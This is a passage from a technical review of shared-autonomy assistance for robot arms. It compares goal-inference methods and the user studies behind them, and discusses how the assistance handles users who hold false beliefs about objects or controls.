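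Each person made five attempts with each of four methods: direct control, blending, hindsight optimization and full autonomy, in which the robot itself chose the bite. The order varied, and the researchers referred to the methods only by number. The table compares hindsight optimization with the other three.

| Measure | Against direct control | Against blending | Against full autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
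| Success rate | higher (p = 0.021) | higher (p = 0.0498) | no significant difference |
| Time | shorter (p < 0.001) | shorter (p < 0.001) | longer (p = 0.001) |
| Mode switches | fewer (p < 0.001) | fewer (p < 0.001) | no significant difference |
| Joystick input | less (p < 0.001) | less (p < 0.001) | more (p < 0.001) |
| Feeling of control | lower (p = 0.008) | lower (p < 0.001) | higher (p < 0.001) |
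| Liking | no significant difference | higher (p = 0.012) | no significant difference |
| Preference ranking | no significant difference | higher (p = 0.006) | no significant difference |

Eight of the 22 people never changed modes with hindsight optimization. Users felt less in control with each step up in autonomy, from direct control to blending, then hindsight optimization, then full autonomy, and each difference was significant. Yet this time they liked hindsight optimization, the faster method, better than blending, even though they felt less in control of it. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025) later found a similar effect on the sense of agency with 24 people.

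Blending did badly because it rarely helped. Its confidence in the goal was below the threshold for helping 69% of the time, and took an average of 29.4 seconds to first reach that threshold. With hindsight optimization, people finished lining up the fork in an average of 18.5 seconds.

The delay was worse in the feeding study because the hard part came first. The fork had to point downwards before it could approach the plate, and the user had to switch modes several times to turn it. Since the fork has to point down for every bite, turning it gave little evidence of which bite the user wanted, so blending didn't help until the easy part at the end. One participant complained that "most of the hard work was done by me". Hindsight optimization could turn the fork straight away because that was useful for all three bites. In the grasping study, the hard part came last, when the hand was already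 close to one object and confidence was high enough for blending to help.

In *Gaze Complements Control Input for Goal Prediction During Assisted Teleoperation*, Aronson and Admoni found a more general reason for blending's uncertainty. Predicting goals from the joystick works well when people's commands are close to optimal for their goal, but less well under modal control.

The study is good evidence that early help saves effort on a hard task. It is weaker evidence about disabled users, since none took part, and it did not test users who are mistaken about where things are, since everyone could see the plate. Direct control ranked above both blending and full autonomy on average, though not significantly, so people did not simply prefer more help. Several disliked full autonomy because it ignored which piece they wanted.

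### The fork that kept going back

The camera and the arm were slightly inaccurate, so the position the robot recorded for a bite was sometimes a little off. Users could see the gap between the fork and the food and tried to close it. Javdani and colleagues report that their method keeps returning the fork to the wrong position while the user tries to correct it.

Here the user's model of the world was more accurate than the robot's, and she was using it correctly. Better goal inference would not have helped, because the robot had identified the right bite. It needed to account for possible errors in its own measurements, but the hindsight optimization model cannot do this because it treats the environment state as known.

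The cost function explains why the fork went back. The robot was meant to ease off as it neared a target so that people could make the final adjustments themselves. But it eased off around the position it had recorded, and its pull grew again as the user moved the fork away towards the real bite. If the recorded position is a centimetre to the left of the food and the pull at that distance is 0.3, the user must keep pushing right at 0.3 just to hold the fork above the food. If she relaxes, the fork moves back towards the recorded position.

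Her corrections also cannot change the robot's estimate of where the bite is. In the model, a push to the right can only mean that she wants a different bite or that her command was imprecise. Staying close to the recorded position also counts as evidence that she wants that bite, because the model's cost function is lower near a target. The longer she hovers a centimetre away, trying to correct the robot, the higher the probability it assigns to the target it is pulling her toward.

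How hard she has to push against the robot depends on how the two commands are weighted. *HARMONIC* (Newman, Aronson and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up on the same task with 24 novices, replaced the plain sum with a weighted average, as in blending, and tried four values for the robot's share, γ. If she and the robot push in opposite directions at full strength, the fork moves her way at a third of full speed when γ = 0.33, and the robot's way at the same speed when γ = 0.67. At γ = 1, her commands serve only as evidence about her goal, and she cannot correct the position directly. Newman and colleagues published the joystick commands and the robot's goal probabilities from 480 trials, which researchers could search for this kind of conflict.

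Aronson and Short analyze how much control the user keeps when the arm carries out only the robot's action. In their simplified model, the robot moves toward the average of the goal positions, weighted by probability, and the user can shift that average only by changing the probabilities. They compare this to controlling a car's speed only through the cruise control. With three bites of food as goals, the user could in principle hold the fork anywhere in the triangle between their recorded positions, by giving commands that keep the probabilities at the right values. If the real bite lies just outside the triangle, no command will keep the fork over it.

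Javdani and colleagues mention the problem in their discussion but do not report how often the fork went back or how many bites failed as a result. They say that some users managed the fine adjustment anyway. Success was slightly higher with hindsight optimization than with full autonomy, though not significantly, and they attribute this to people correcting the robot's small errors. So the user's corrections were probably useful even with a method that resisted them.

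The kitchen and fork examples show that the method can fail whether the user is wrong or right. It speeds up a user who is wrong about where the mug is, because her commands fit one of the goals on its list. It also resists a user who is right about where the food is, because her commands don't fit any of the listed goals.

### Whom people blamed

Users' comments after the feeding study suggest that they often wouldn't point out this kind of error. Eight people failed to get a bite in a fully autonomous trial, and five of them commented on the algorithm's failure. Under direct control, where the robot gave no help, 19 people failed at least once, but only two commented on their own performance. Others said that the system "seemed off for some reason" or had not done what they intended. One blamed the viewpoint and another the joystick.

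With blending and hindsight optimization, people did not blame the system for failures such as a misaligned fork, even when the algorithm was at fault. This finding comes from optional written comments by a small group, so it is weak evidence about blame in general. But if the pattern holds, a robot's mistakes about the world are most likely to go unreported under shared control. A person who has been pushing against the robot and then misses the food may not realise that the robot was wrong about where the food was.

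### Letting go when the user resists

Javdani and colleagues suggest that the robot should detect when a user is trying to make a fine adjustment and reduce its help. Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, built a system that does something similar. It updates goal probabilities with Bayes' rule in much the same way, though a language model proposes the goals. It then compares the user's command, averaged over a second, with the motion it would make for each goal. If the command points away from all of these, the robot stops helping. Fu and colleagues intend this to cover both a goal missing from the list and the wrong kind of help for a listed goal.

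They also limit the robot's influence. No goal's probability can go above 0.95, which limits the runaway confidence that Aronson and Short describe. The robot helps only when one goal's probability passes 0.8, and then its share of the blended command is 0.1 and the user's is 0.9. If the robot pulled the fork left at full speed while the user pushed right at full speed, the fork would still move right at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 of full speed.

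Twelve people tried the system on tabletop tasks, and 11 preferred it to direct control and two other assisted methods. They were about as fast and successful as with direct control but spent less time using the joystick. The study did not test objects that were somewhere other than where the system had recorded them, so we can only infer how it would handle a bite of food in the wrong position. It would probably stop guiding the fork if the user pushed away from all three recorded positions. If the real bite lay in the direction of another recorded position, her correction would look like a change of goal and the robot might keep helping, though too weakly to stop her.

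The same rule does not help the user in the kitchen. Her push to the left matches the robot's motion towards the glass, so there is no conflict to detect.

The user's eyes might reveal her mistake sooner than her hand does. Aronson and Admoni (2018), in *Gaze for Error Detection During Human-Robot Shared Manipulation*, examined recordings of 24 people doing the fork task. When the task went normally, people looked almost entirely at the fork or the food. When the arm blocked their view, they moved their heads, and when one of its joints got in the way, they looked at the joint. Each of these happened at least five times. Aronson and Admoni propose that a robot should learn what normal gaze looks like and, when a user's gaze departs from it, fix the problem if it can identify it or return full manual control if it cannot.

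They had not yet built or tested such a system. It might well miss a misplaced bite, since the user would keep looking at the fork and the food as usual. It looks more promising for someone who cannot find what she wants. In their example, a person searches a table for a block hidden by the robot's arm, and the robot could move out of the way or point out the block. In the kitchen, though, the user would look confidently at the wrong side of the table and start to search only once she saw that the mug was not there.

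## Commands that fit no goal the robot knows

Blending and hindsight optimization both choose among the goals on a list. If the user wants something else, Bayes' rule still divides a total probability of 1 among the listed goals, so one of them can get a probability near 1 just because the others fit the user's commands even worse.

Suppose the user in the kitchen wants a napkin, which lies close to her and isn't on the robot's list of goals. She steers the hand back towards it, away from both the mug and the glass. The HERB predictor scores each goal by wasted cost, which is the cost of her path minus that of the best direct path to the goal. After ten time steps, say, her wasted cost is 15 for the glass and 19 for the mug. The exponential is then e^−15, or about 0.0000003, for the glass and 55 times smaller for the mug. Both are tiny because her movement fits neither goal. But after the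 robot multiplies them by the priors, 0.3 for the glass and 0.7 for the mug, and rescales the results to add up to 1, the glass has a probability of 0.96.

In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) produced this effect in simulation by moving an arm along the best path to a goal that was not on the robot's list. The probability the robot assigned to one of the listed goals quickly went to 1. A rule that based the robot's share of control on that probability would have left the user with no control.

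### The drawer and the notepad

*Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a failure of this kind. The robot used Bayesian inference to work out the user's goal, but the only goals it considered were a notepad and a roll of tape. The user wanted to open a drawer next to the notepad. At first the robot's help was useful, because the drawer and the notepad were both straight ahead. By the time the user turned towards the drawer, the robot had inferred with high confidence that the target was the notepad. It kept pulling towards the notepad while the user pushed towards the drawer, and the arm got stuck between them. This is a single illustrative case, so we can't infer from it how often such deadlocks happen.

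Repeating the task doesn't help, because the drawer is still missing from the robot's list of goals. Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey (2022) write in *SARI* that in such cases today's arms "assume that the human has made a mistake". That description is loose, since these robots don't represent mistaken beliefs. They treat any motion away from the listed goals as imprecise steering towards one of them.

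### Scoring whether any goal fits

Zurek and colleagues' remedy is to ask how well the best goal explains the user's path, as well as whether it explains the path better than the other goals do. They start from the usual user model:

P(path | goal) ∝ exp(−β × cost of path)

The number β sets how closely the robot expects people to follow the cheapest path. At β = 0 every path is equally likely, and at a high β only near-perfect paths are likely. Most systems fix β at 1. Zurek and colleagues instead estimate it separately for each goal, by finding the value that makes the user's path so far most likely. With the same approximation as in the HERB predictor, the part of the likelihood that depends on β is

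exp(−β × wasted cost) × β^(tk/2)

where t is the number of time steps so far and k is the number of directions in which the user can command motion. The first factor shrinks as β rises and the second grows, and their product is largest when β = tk / (2 × wasted cost). Zurek and colleagues also add a constant, λ, which comes from a prior that favours low values and keeps β finite when the path is perfect:

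β = tk / (2 × (λ + wasted cost))

Because t is in the numerator, a user can waste more over a long task before the robot loses confidence. The robot's share of the blended command, α, is 1 − 1/β when β is above 1, and zero otherwise.

If t = 10, k = 2 and λ = 1 for the napkin, the glass gets a β of 20 / (2 × 16), or about 0.63, and the mug gets 0.5. Both are below 1, so the user has full control, even though the glass has a probability of 0.96. If she had steered almost straight to the glass and wasted only 1 unit, β would have been 5 and the robot's share would have been 0.8.

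If β stays below a threshold for every listed goal, the robot infers that a goal is missing and prompts the user to demonstrate it. It then uses inverse reinforcement learning to search for a cost function that assigns low values to the demonstrated paths, and adds this function to its list of goals. A cost function can describe a skill such as pouring as well as a place to reach, so the robot can compare both kinds of goal in the same way.

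### Tests on a simulated arm

Zurek and colleagues ran a case study with a simulated seven-jointed JACO arm under expert control, using eight keys to move and turn the hand. The tasks were to reach a listed goal, reach an unlisted goal and pour from a cup at an unlisted place. They compared the confidence method with a form of blending in which the robot's share of control rises as the hand nears the predicted goal. The paths for both unlisted tasks passed close to a listed goal, and there the blending robot took control and pulled the arm towards that goal. With the confidence method, the robot's share stayed at zero in both unlisted tasks. In the listed task, the robot took over gradually as its confidence grew.

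Eleven people, ten of them men and most with a technical background, then tried the same tasks in the simulator. When the goal was listed, the confidence method did about as well as blending. Compared with no assistance, it required fewer key presses (p < 0.0001) and kept people closer to the intended path (p = 0.0013). On the unlisted tasks, it required fewer key presses than blending (p = 0.0005) and led to smaller errors (p = 0.005), and its results were almost the same as with no assistance. On the pouring task, blending moved the arm smoothly to the wrong place and kept people from pouring. It scored well on an efficiency measure based on the arm's speed only because of that smooth movement.

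After five demonstrations of each unlisted task, the robot could help with both. With its help, people reached the new goal with fewer key presses than they did unaided, but no more accurately. For pouring, the confidence method reduced both key presses (p < 0.0001) and the speed-based cost (p = 0.0054). Before the robot had learned these tasks, people rated every method poorly for understanding them and being useful, even though handing back control had prevented harm.

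### Learning without asking

Jonnavittula and Losey's robot learns from ordinary use, so it does not have to ask for demonstrations. It stores each session and periodically retrains three neural networks. One infers the task from the user's recent commands, and another reproduces the motion she made in similar sessions. The third, a discriminator, estimates whether the current session resembles any stored one and sets the robot's share of control accordingly. The researchers train the discriminator to recognise unfamiliar behaviour by using distorted versions of the stored sessions as examples.

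Ten people each reached for a cup and opened a drawer nine times. Nobody told the robot what the tasks were, and it retrained after every three attempts. After three to six repetitions, people spent less of their time steering than they did without help. One participant said that "by the end I didn't provide any assistance". *SARI* adds studies of the method, including a pilot with a disabled person who regularly uses a wheelchair-mounted arm.

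Fu and colleagues get a similar improvement from skills that a language model writes as code and revises after the user's corrections. When the robot had no skill for a task, people had to steer it through the whole first attempt. By the third attempt, they succeeded every time within the 90-second limit, compared with about 67% for blending with a pretrained vision-language-action model.

### Treating a mistake as noise

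In Zurek and colleagues' method, β changes during a task, whereas an earlier approach fits one value to each person. Jain and Argall (2018), in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, call β a rationality index, meant to cover whatever makes a user's commands less than ideal, such as a limited interface, an impairment, an obstacle or a distraction. In that work they used the same value for everyone.

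Jain (2019), in *Mathematical Models for Human-Robot Systems in Assistive Robotics*, fit β separately for each of 30 people, six of whom had a spinal cord injury, muscular dystrophy or cerebral palsy. Each person steered a MICO arm in a practice task with either a joystick or a sip-and-puff straw, and the software chose the β that best predicted their goals. On later trials, people's own values predicted their goals significantly better than other people's values did (p < 0.001). The fitted values were higher for the joystick than for the straw. But for the disabled users, goals were often harder to infer from the joystick, perhaps because tremor or limited hand movement made its signals noisier. This is weak evidence because only three disabled users used each interface.

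A personal β handles unsteady commands well because random errors point in different directions and tend to cancel out, but a false belief produces the same wrong command each time. In the kitchen example, the assumed steering accuracy of 0.9 makes a push to the left nine times as likely from someone heading left as from someone heading right. Halving β reduces that ratio to three, which corresponds to an accuracy of 0.75. After one mistaken push, the probability of the glass is then 0.56 instead of 0.79, but a second push raises it to 0.79, so the lower β delays the robot's error by one push. At β = 0 the robot would keep its correct guess about the mug, but only by ignoring the joystick entirely.

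The fitted β also reflects how well a person steers, not how much she knows about the table, because Jain assumes that the user and the robot both know the possible goals. The robot would therefore give a skilled driver's mistaken push more weight than a less skilled driver's.

A fitted β would not necessarily protect the user who wants the napkin either. Jain and Argall define the robot's confidence as the gap between the two highest goal probabilities. The robot starts to help when the gap passes 0.3, and its share of control reaches the maximum of 0.7 when the gap is above 0.9. Probabilities of 0.96 and 0.04 give a gap of 0.92, so the robot would give its full help towards the glass. Jain and Argall warn that helping towards the wrong goal can be worse than not helping.

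### Escaping a wrong first guess

When a user realizes she has been reaching for the wrong object, the robot needs to change its guess quickly. With hindsight optimization, it took ten pushes to the right to undo ten to the left. Jain and Argall's model speeds this up by assuming a 10% chance at every step that the user has switched goals. Even if the robot was certain the user wanted the glass, this lowers the glass's probability to 0.9 before the next command. One push to the right then makes the mug and the glass equally likely, and a second raises the mug to 0.9. In Jain's trials, this model recovered quickly when people changed goals partway, but the path-based predictor from the HERB work could not recover.

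Updating the probabilities is not enough if the joystick no longer lets the user move towards the other object. Jeon, Losey and Sadigh (2020) encountered this problem in *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions*, where a neural network turns a push on one or two joystick axes into motion of the whole arm. While the robot is unsure of the goal, pushing left or right chooses between objects. Once it is confident, the same pushes adjust how the arm handles the chosen object, such as whether it grasps a cup from the top or the side.

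Jeon and colleagues simulated users who steered towards the wrong coffee cup of two for a set number of steps and then tried to reach the other. The later these users changed direction, the harder it was to steer the arm away from the first cup. Once the robot was confident that the user wanted the first cup, the joystick controlled only the grasp and could not move the arm to the other cup.

Jeon and colleagues solved this by rewarding the network during training for keeping a route open to every goal. They measured how open the routes were with entropy, which is zero if every push leads to the same cup and highest if the pushes are evenly divided between the two. With this reward, simulated users could switch cups. But these users steered almost perfectly as soon as they changed their minds, and the researchers did not test midway switches with real people. A real user who has just found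 a glass where she expected her mug may well hesitate or push the wrong way first.

### When the new goal is a mistake

None of these experiments was designed to test people who were wrong about where things were. Zurek and colleagues even showed participants an example path before each task. We can still work out what their method would do with a mistaken user.

Suppose the carer has moved the mug to the right and left nothing in its old place. The user steers left, towards bare table. Her path is inefficient for every goal on the robot's list, so β falls below 1 and the robot gives her full control. This is better than the deadlock at the drawer, because the robot doesn't resist her commands or steer her towards something else. But it wrongly treats her as having a new goal, when she still wants the mug, which is on its list, and thinks it is in its old place. The robot therefore stops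 helping her even though it has the mug's current location.

Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that a very unsteady user reaching for a listed goal looks like someone with a new one. A low β cannot distinguish a user who is mistaken about the table from either of these. The robot would need other evidence, such as a record that the mug used to stand exactly where the user is heading. *GUIDER* (2026) distinguishes between estimating what a user wants and deciding how to intervene. On that view, a robot with low confidence need not always withdraw, and could instead check its record of the table.

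A robot that learns from the user's commands could learn to repeat her mistake. Asking for five demonstrations gives some protection, because she would probably notice during the first that the mug was gone. Jonnavittula and Losey's robot lacks this protection because it learns silently. It would store the reach to the empty spot along with whatever she did next, and might later repeat the whole detour.

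That robot's own learned behaviour could also be out of date. Its networks use the arm's joint positions and the user's commands, but not the positions of objects. If it had learned to fetch the mug from the left, it could keep reaching left after the carer moved the mug, just as the user does. Fu and colleagues' skills are less prone to this problem because they look up each object's current position when they run.

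In the original story, where the carer has swapped the mug and the glass, the confidence method would detect nothing wrong, because a straight path to the left is optimal for someone who wants the glass. With the same numbers as before, β is 20 / (2 × 1) = 10 and the robot's share is 0.9. Taking her usual preference for the mug into account might have raised a doubt, but Zurek and colleagues give every goal the same prior.

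Newer systems try to avoid leaving out goals by having an AI model propose them during the task. *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026) notes that the top guess of vision-language models often switches back and forth. A longer list of goals also makes a mistaken command more likely to match one of them. If the user's commands match none of the current proposals, Fu and colleagues' system tells the language model, which proposes others. If the user reaches towards a bare part of the table, the model might suggest wiping it, and the robot would then help her reach a place where there is nothing she wants.

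## Users with a wrong idea of how the device moves

A user can know where her mug is and still miss it if she misjudges how far a push on the joystick will move the robot's hand. The methods covered so far would treat her overshoot as poor steering or as a sign that she wants something else. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) instead assumes that her command is close to the best one for a device that behaves the way she thinks it does. If the software can estimate how she thinks the device behaves, it can work out the movement she intended.

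Users who misunderstand how a device moves make systematic errors. Reddy and colleagues cite a classic finding that people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia when they judge how objects will move. Someone who drives a heavy arm with that belief will repeatedly overshoot in the same direction. Lowering a rationality parameter would not correct for this, because it treats errors as random.

### Fitting the belief to the behaviour

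In the user model, a command is more probable the more the user expects to gain from it:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a))

What she expects to gain depends on where she thinks the command will take the device:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Here s is the device's current state, a is the command, and s′ is a possible next state. R is the reward for that step, V(s′) is the value of the next state, and γ makes later rewards count for less. T is the probability the user assigns to each next state, so it represents her belief about how the device moves. Q is a value, so higher is better, whereas in hindsight optimization it was a cost.

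Goal inference usually sets T to the real dynamics and solves for R, which describes the goal. Reddy and colleagues instead give people tasks with known goals, which fixes R, and search for the T that makes the observed commands most probable. A penalty keeps Q and T consistent with the second equation.

Suppose that a full push moves the hand 5 cm, but the user believes it moves the hand 2 cm. The researchers have asked her to bring the hand to a mark, and it is now 2 cm short. Assume for simplicity that she can only push or wait, looks one step ahead, and receives a reward of minus the remaining distance in centimetres. A push would carry the hand 3 cm past the mark, so pushing is worth −3 and waiting is worth −2. A user who knew this would push with a probability of about 0.27. A user who believes that a push moves the hand 2 cm expects to land on the mark, so she values pushing at 0 and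 pushes with a probability of about 0.88. One push is therefore 3.3 times as probable under the false belief as under the true one, and three pushes in the same situation are about 35 times as probable.

### From the expected movement to the corrected command

Once the software has an estimate of T, it can help without knowing the goal. It uses T to predict the result the user expects from her command, then executes the action whose real result is most similar:

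executed action = the a that minimises D_KL(T(s′ | s, user's command) ‖ T_real(s′ | s, a))

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the arm moves in proportion to the push, with no randomness, the software only has to find the push that really produces the movement the user expects.

| User's command | Movement she intends | Movement without correction | Corrected command | Movement with correction |
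|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full push | 2 cm | 5 cm | 0.4 of a full push | 2 cm |
| Half push | 1 cm | 2.5 cm | 0.2 of a full push | 1 cm |
| Three full pushes | 6 cm | 15 cm | three pushes at 0.4 | 6 cm |

This correction works only if the arm can make the movement she expects. Suppose she expected 2 cm, but she used an on-off switch and every press moved the hand 5 cm. The software could then choose between 5 cm, which is 3 cm too far, and no movement, which is 2 cm too short. If it always picked the closer result, the hand would never move. If she expected 5 cm from an arm that can move only 2 cm at a time, no correction could make up the difference.

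### Simulated users with scrambled controls

Reddy and colleagues first tested the method on simulated users, whose beliefs they could set. In a grid of 49 squares, some users mixed up the four direction buttons in the same way everywhere, and others mixed them up differently from square to square. The software identified the consistent mix-up much more easily, and it did better when it had data on the user aiming for more targets.

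In another simulation, the user had to steer a point to a target with the arrow keys. The keys controlled acceleration, but the user believed that they set the speed directly and that there was no inertia. Without help, the point swung back and forth around the target or left the area. The software correctly inferred both false beliefs, and with its help the point mostly went straight to the target.

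These tests show that the calculation works when its assumptions hold. The simulated users acted almost perfectly on their false beliefs, as the method requires. In the steering task, the software learned from 1,000 attempts at each of 49 targets, which is more practice data than any disabled person could be expected to provide.

### Twelve people and a lunar lander

The study with real people used far less data. Nine men and three women, with an average age of 24, played *Lunar Lander*, a computer game in which the player uses a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. After a short practice, each person played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without. Because the researchers varied the order, they fitted each person's assistance model to the unassisted play of earlier participants.

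The fitted model was a version of the game that ran more slowly than the real one, with weaker forces. This matched how people played, since they seemed to underestimate gravity and often crashed. With assistance, they landed successfully significantly more often and crashed significantly less often (p < 0.0001 for both). Their average ratings, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), also improved:

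| Statement | Without assistance | With assistance | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 | < 0.01 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 | > 0.05 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 | < 0.01 |
| I improved over time | 3.08 | 5.83 | < 0.0001 |
| I enjoyed playing the game | 3.92 | 5.92 | < 0.001 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 | < 0.001 |
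| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 | < 0.001 |

Crashes remained common even with assistance (last row). The software made the lander move more as people already expected, so their rating for understanding the physics does not necessarily mean they learned how the real lander moves.

It is less clear that the players held a false belief. In a published review of the paper, a reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2018) asked whether poor control might come from having too little time to choose the right action. The question was about the grid, where the users were simulated, but it applies better to the lander, because a player who knows how strong gravity is but reacts too slowly would also do better in a slower game. Reddy and colleagues themselves suggest that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because the full one takes too much thought.

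The assistance cut the lander's average speed by 30%, and players went from 18 actions a minute to 84. Both changes would help a slow player as much as one who is wrong about how the lander moves. The study did not compare the assistance with only slowing the lander down, so it is good evidence that the assistance helps but weaker evidence about why.

The models fitted to each person's own play matched those fitted to earlier participants, perhaps because the players all had the same misconception. But the software chose among only 100 random combinations of physics settings, and game speed mattered far more than the other settings, so it could have missed smaller differences between people.

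### What the software has to know in advance

Unlike a player in a game, someone using a robot arm in a kitchen isn't given an exact definition of success. The same reviewer asked how researchers would get people to pursue a specified reward in a real application. If the user stops the arm 2 cm short of a cup because she is afraid of knocking it over, software that assumes she wants to reach it as fast as possible may conclude that she misjudges how the arm moves.

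When the user's goal is unknown, the same command can fit several combinations of goal and belief. The user who pushed when she was 2 cm short of the mark may have wanted to reach it and expected to move 2 cm, or she may have wanted a spot 5 cm ahead and correctly expected to move 5 cm. A single known goal isn't enough either, because any behaviour then fits a user who thinks every command leads straight to that goal. Reddy and colleagues reduce this problem by using several goals. They also try limiting the possible beliefs to ones in which each command has the effect of some real action, as when a user mixes up two buttons. This restriction helped when the simulated user's mix-up was the same everywhere, but gave uneven results when it varied from place to place.

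Another NeurIPS reviewer argued that the software should learn goals and beliefs together, because people who poorly understand a device will usually adapt their goals. Reddy and colleagues used simulated users to compare their method with one that learns both together. The joint method did better than chance but much worse than theirs, which first learned users' beliefs from known goals. A third reviewer objected to the assumption that users choose almost perfectly given beliefs that may be completely wrong, because real users can have a false belief and also choose badly.

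Experiments with monkeys suggest that even skilled users can have false beliefs about a device. Golub, Yu and Chase (2015), in *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, recorded dozens of neurons while two monkeys used their brain activity to move a cursor. The monkeys hit nearly every target, but they seemed to expect the cursor to respond differently than it did, and this mismatch explained about 65% of their errors. When the cursor took a roundabout path, the brain activity was often consistent with an attempt to move it straight to the target. But the researchers could not find the mismatch from the cursor's movements alone. A joystick provides only a few numbers at a time, so its signals may reveal less about a user's beliefs than the lander study suggests.

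### When the user learns

Reddy and colleagues assume that the user's belief stays fixed while the software learns and uses it. They consider this reasonable for people who have had some practice but still find a device unintuitive. The assumption is less reasonable for a new user, who may correct her own belief within minutes.

Suppose the user learns, during a session without help, that a full push moves the hand 5 cm. To move it 2 cm, she now correctly gives 0.4 of a full push. If the software still assumes she expects a full push to move the hand 2 cm, it also multiplies her command by 0.4, and the hand moves only 0.8 cm. She has little chance to correct her belief while the assistance is on, though, because every full push then moves the hand 2 cm, as she expects.

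In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) tried to correct the user's belief instead. They trained a neural network on 12 people's first attempts at driving a robot arm to predict how a user's belief changes after each movement. The robot then chose motions that would bring the user's belief closer to the truth while interfering as little as possible.

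Ten other people steered a JACO arm around four targets with finger gestures, while software made the arm respond with a constant bias in one direction. In the teaching condition, the robot exaggerated the bias at first, so that people would notice and allow for it. People's commands were significantly closer to ideal in this condition than when they learned by themselves (p = 0.001), but they did not feel that they controlled the arm better (p = 0.689) or understood it better (p = 0.299). Each person had only three attempts of about a minute in each condition, which may have been too little time for them to notice a difference.

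A user also has to learn how the assistance behaves. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) points out that operators may misunderstand the robot's policy and change their assumptions as they work with it. The paper therefore proposes that the robot estimate their behaviour during use instead of assuming they act with full knowledge.

### Correcting a slip

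A user may slip without holding a false belief, so the software of Gopinath and colleagues estimates the intended sip or puff rather than a belief. They measured each person's slips by asking for a particular sip or puff and recording what the person did. They tested knowledge of the controls separately, by showing an action and asking which sip or puff would produce it.

Suppose a hard puff changes the mode and a soft puff moves the arm. The machine registers a soft puff, but the next step in the planned path is a mode change, so the software gives the mode change a prior of 0.95. This user's hard puffs register as soft 20% of the time, and her soft puffs register correctly 90% of the time. Multiplying each prior by the probability of a soft reading gives 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19 for a mode change and 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 for motion, so the probability that she meant to change mode is about 0.81.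 If that is high enough, the software changes the mode. Without information about the path, each action would have a prior of 0.5, the probability would be only 0.18, and the software would leave her command unchanged.

Gopinath and colleagues had ten participants make 360 attempts, each limited to 50 seconds. A third of the attempts were without help, a third with blocking and a third with replacement. Replacement saved time and effort and significantly raised the share of successful attempts. Successful attempts needed only the minimum of five mode changes with either kind of help, but up to three times as many without it. Gopinath and colleagues also report that their assistance significantly reduced frustration and improved satisfaction.

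Although blocking was slower than no help, people rated it more efficient and easier to use. Without help, a user who repeated a wrong mode change could still reach the right mode, because the robot had three modes and two changes in the wrong direction led to the same mode as one in the right direction. Gopinath and colleagues suggest that blocking could be useful for training, because the user has to find the right input herself.

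Some simulated users were unsure which sip or puff produced which action. The less reliably users knew the controls, the less either kind of help benefited them compared with no help. Correcting slips is therefore a poor substitute for teaching someone the controls.

Nejati Javaremi, Loke and Argall (2024), in *Interface-Aware Assistance for 7-DoF Robot Arm Teleoperation*, removed the need for a known path. Their software intervenes only when a command would make the arm hit something. It treats the command as a slip and replaces it with an estimate of what the user meant, or blocks it if the estimate is too uncertain. Two people with spinal cord injuries used a sip-and-puff straw to move a cup from a shelf to a table with a real arm, twice with help and twice without.

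The first participant, a woman who had driven a powered wheelchair for 20 years, completed every attempt. She had two collisions without help and none with it. The second participant, a man who did not use a powered wheelchair, had 11 collisions without help and none with it. His attempts were about 30% shorter with help, but he completed only one of his two attempts in each condition. Both reported slightly lower workloads with help but found the robot obstructive and confusing. Two people are too few to show how well the method works, but their reactions show that users do not always welcome correction, even when it prevents collisions. The software would also block or change a movement as if it were a slip when the user was deliberately pushing against an object or heading for an obstacle they had not seen.

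### Why a replaced command can feel like obedience

The lander's software replaced people's actions, yet they agreed much more strongly than in the unassisted game that their intended actions were carried out. They agreed at least as strongly that their actions were carried out, although the unassisted game had executed every action exactly as they gave it.

People probably judge whether a device obeys them by comparing its movement with what they expected. If a user expects the hand to move 2 cm and it does, she has no reason to object, or even to notice that the software changed her command. Gopinath and colleagues describe their software as correcting slips "without the user's awareness". But with hindsight optimization, people felt less in control even when they finished faster, because the robot added motion they had not asked for.

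The lander study cannot confirm this explanation, because the assisted players also landed more often, and people may feel more in control of anything that goes well. A better test would compare the method with assistance that was equally successful but moved the lander in ways people did not expect.

A user may think that pushing the control left moves the robot's hand right. Software that has learned this belief would move the hand right when she pushes left. A carer who knew the controls would think the software was overriding her, but the user would see the arm doing as she asked. If the software were wrong about her belief, or she had since learned the controls, the hand would move in the opposite direction from the one she wanted, and her attempts to correct it would also move it the wrong way.

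Even a perfect estimate of her belief about the controls would not help her if she was wrong about where the mug is.

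## Correcting what the user sees instead of the command

A user's false belief about where the mug is comes from what she has seen or failed to see, so software could change what she sees instead of her commands. Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2020), in *Assisted Perception*, call this approach assistive state estimation. The assistant, a program with its own sensors, alters her observations so that her flawed way of interpreting them leads her to a true belief. She then decides what to do, and the device carries out her command unchanged.

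### Choosing what to show

At each moment the assistant updates its own belief b, a probability for each possible state of the world. It also has a model of the user, b_H, which predicts what she would believe after seeing any given picture. It shows her the picture õ that brings the predicted belief closest to its own:

shown picture = the õ that minimises D_KL(b(state) ‖ b_H(state | õ))

D_KL measures the difference between two probability distributions, as it did in the correction for device dynamics. The user's goal does not appear in the formula, so the assistant can help without knowing what she wants.

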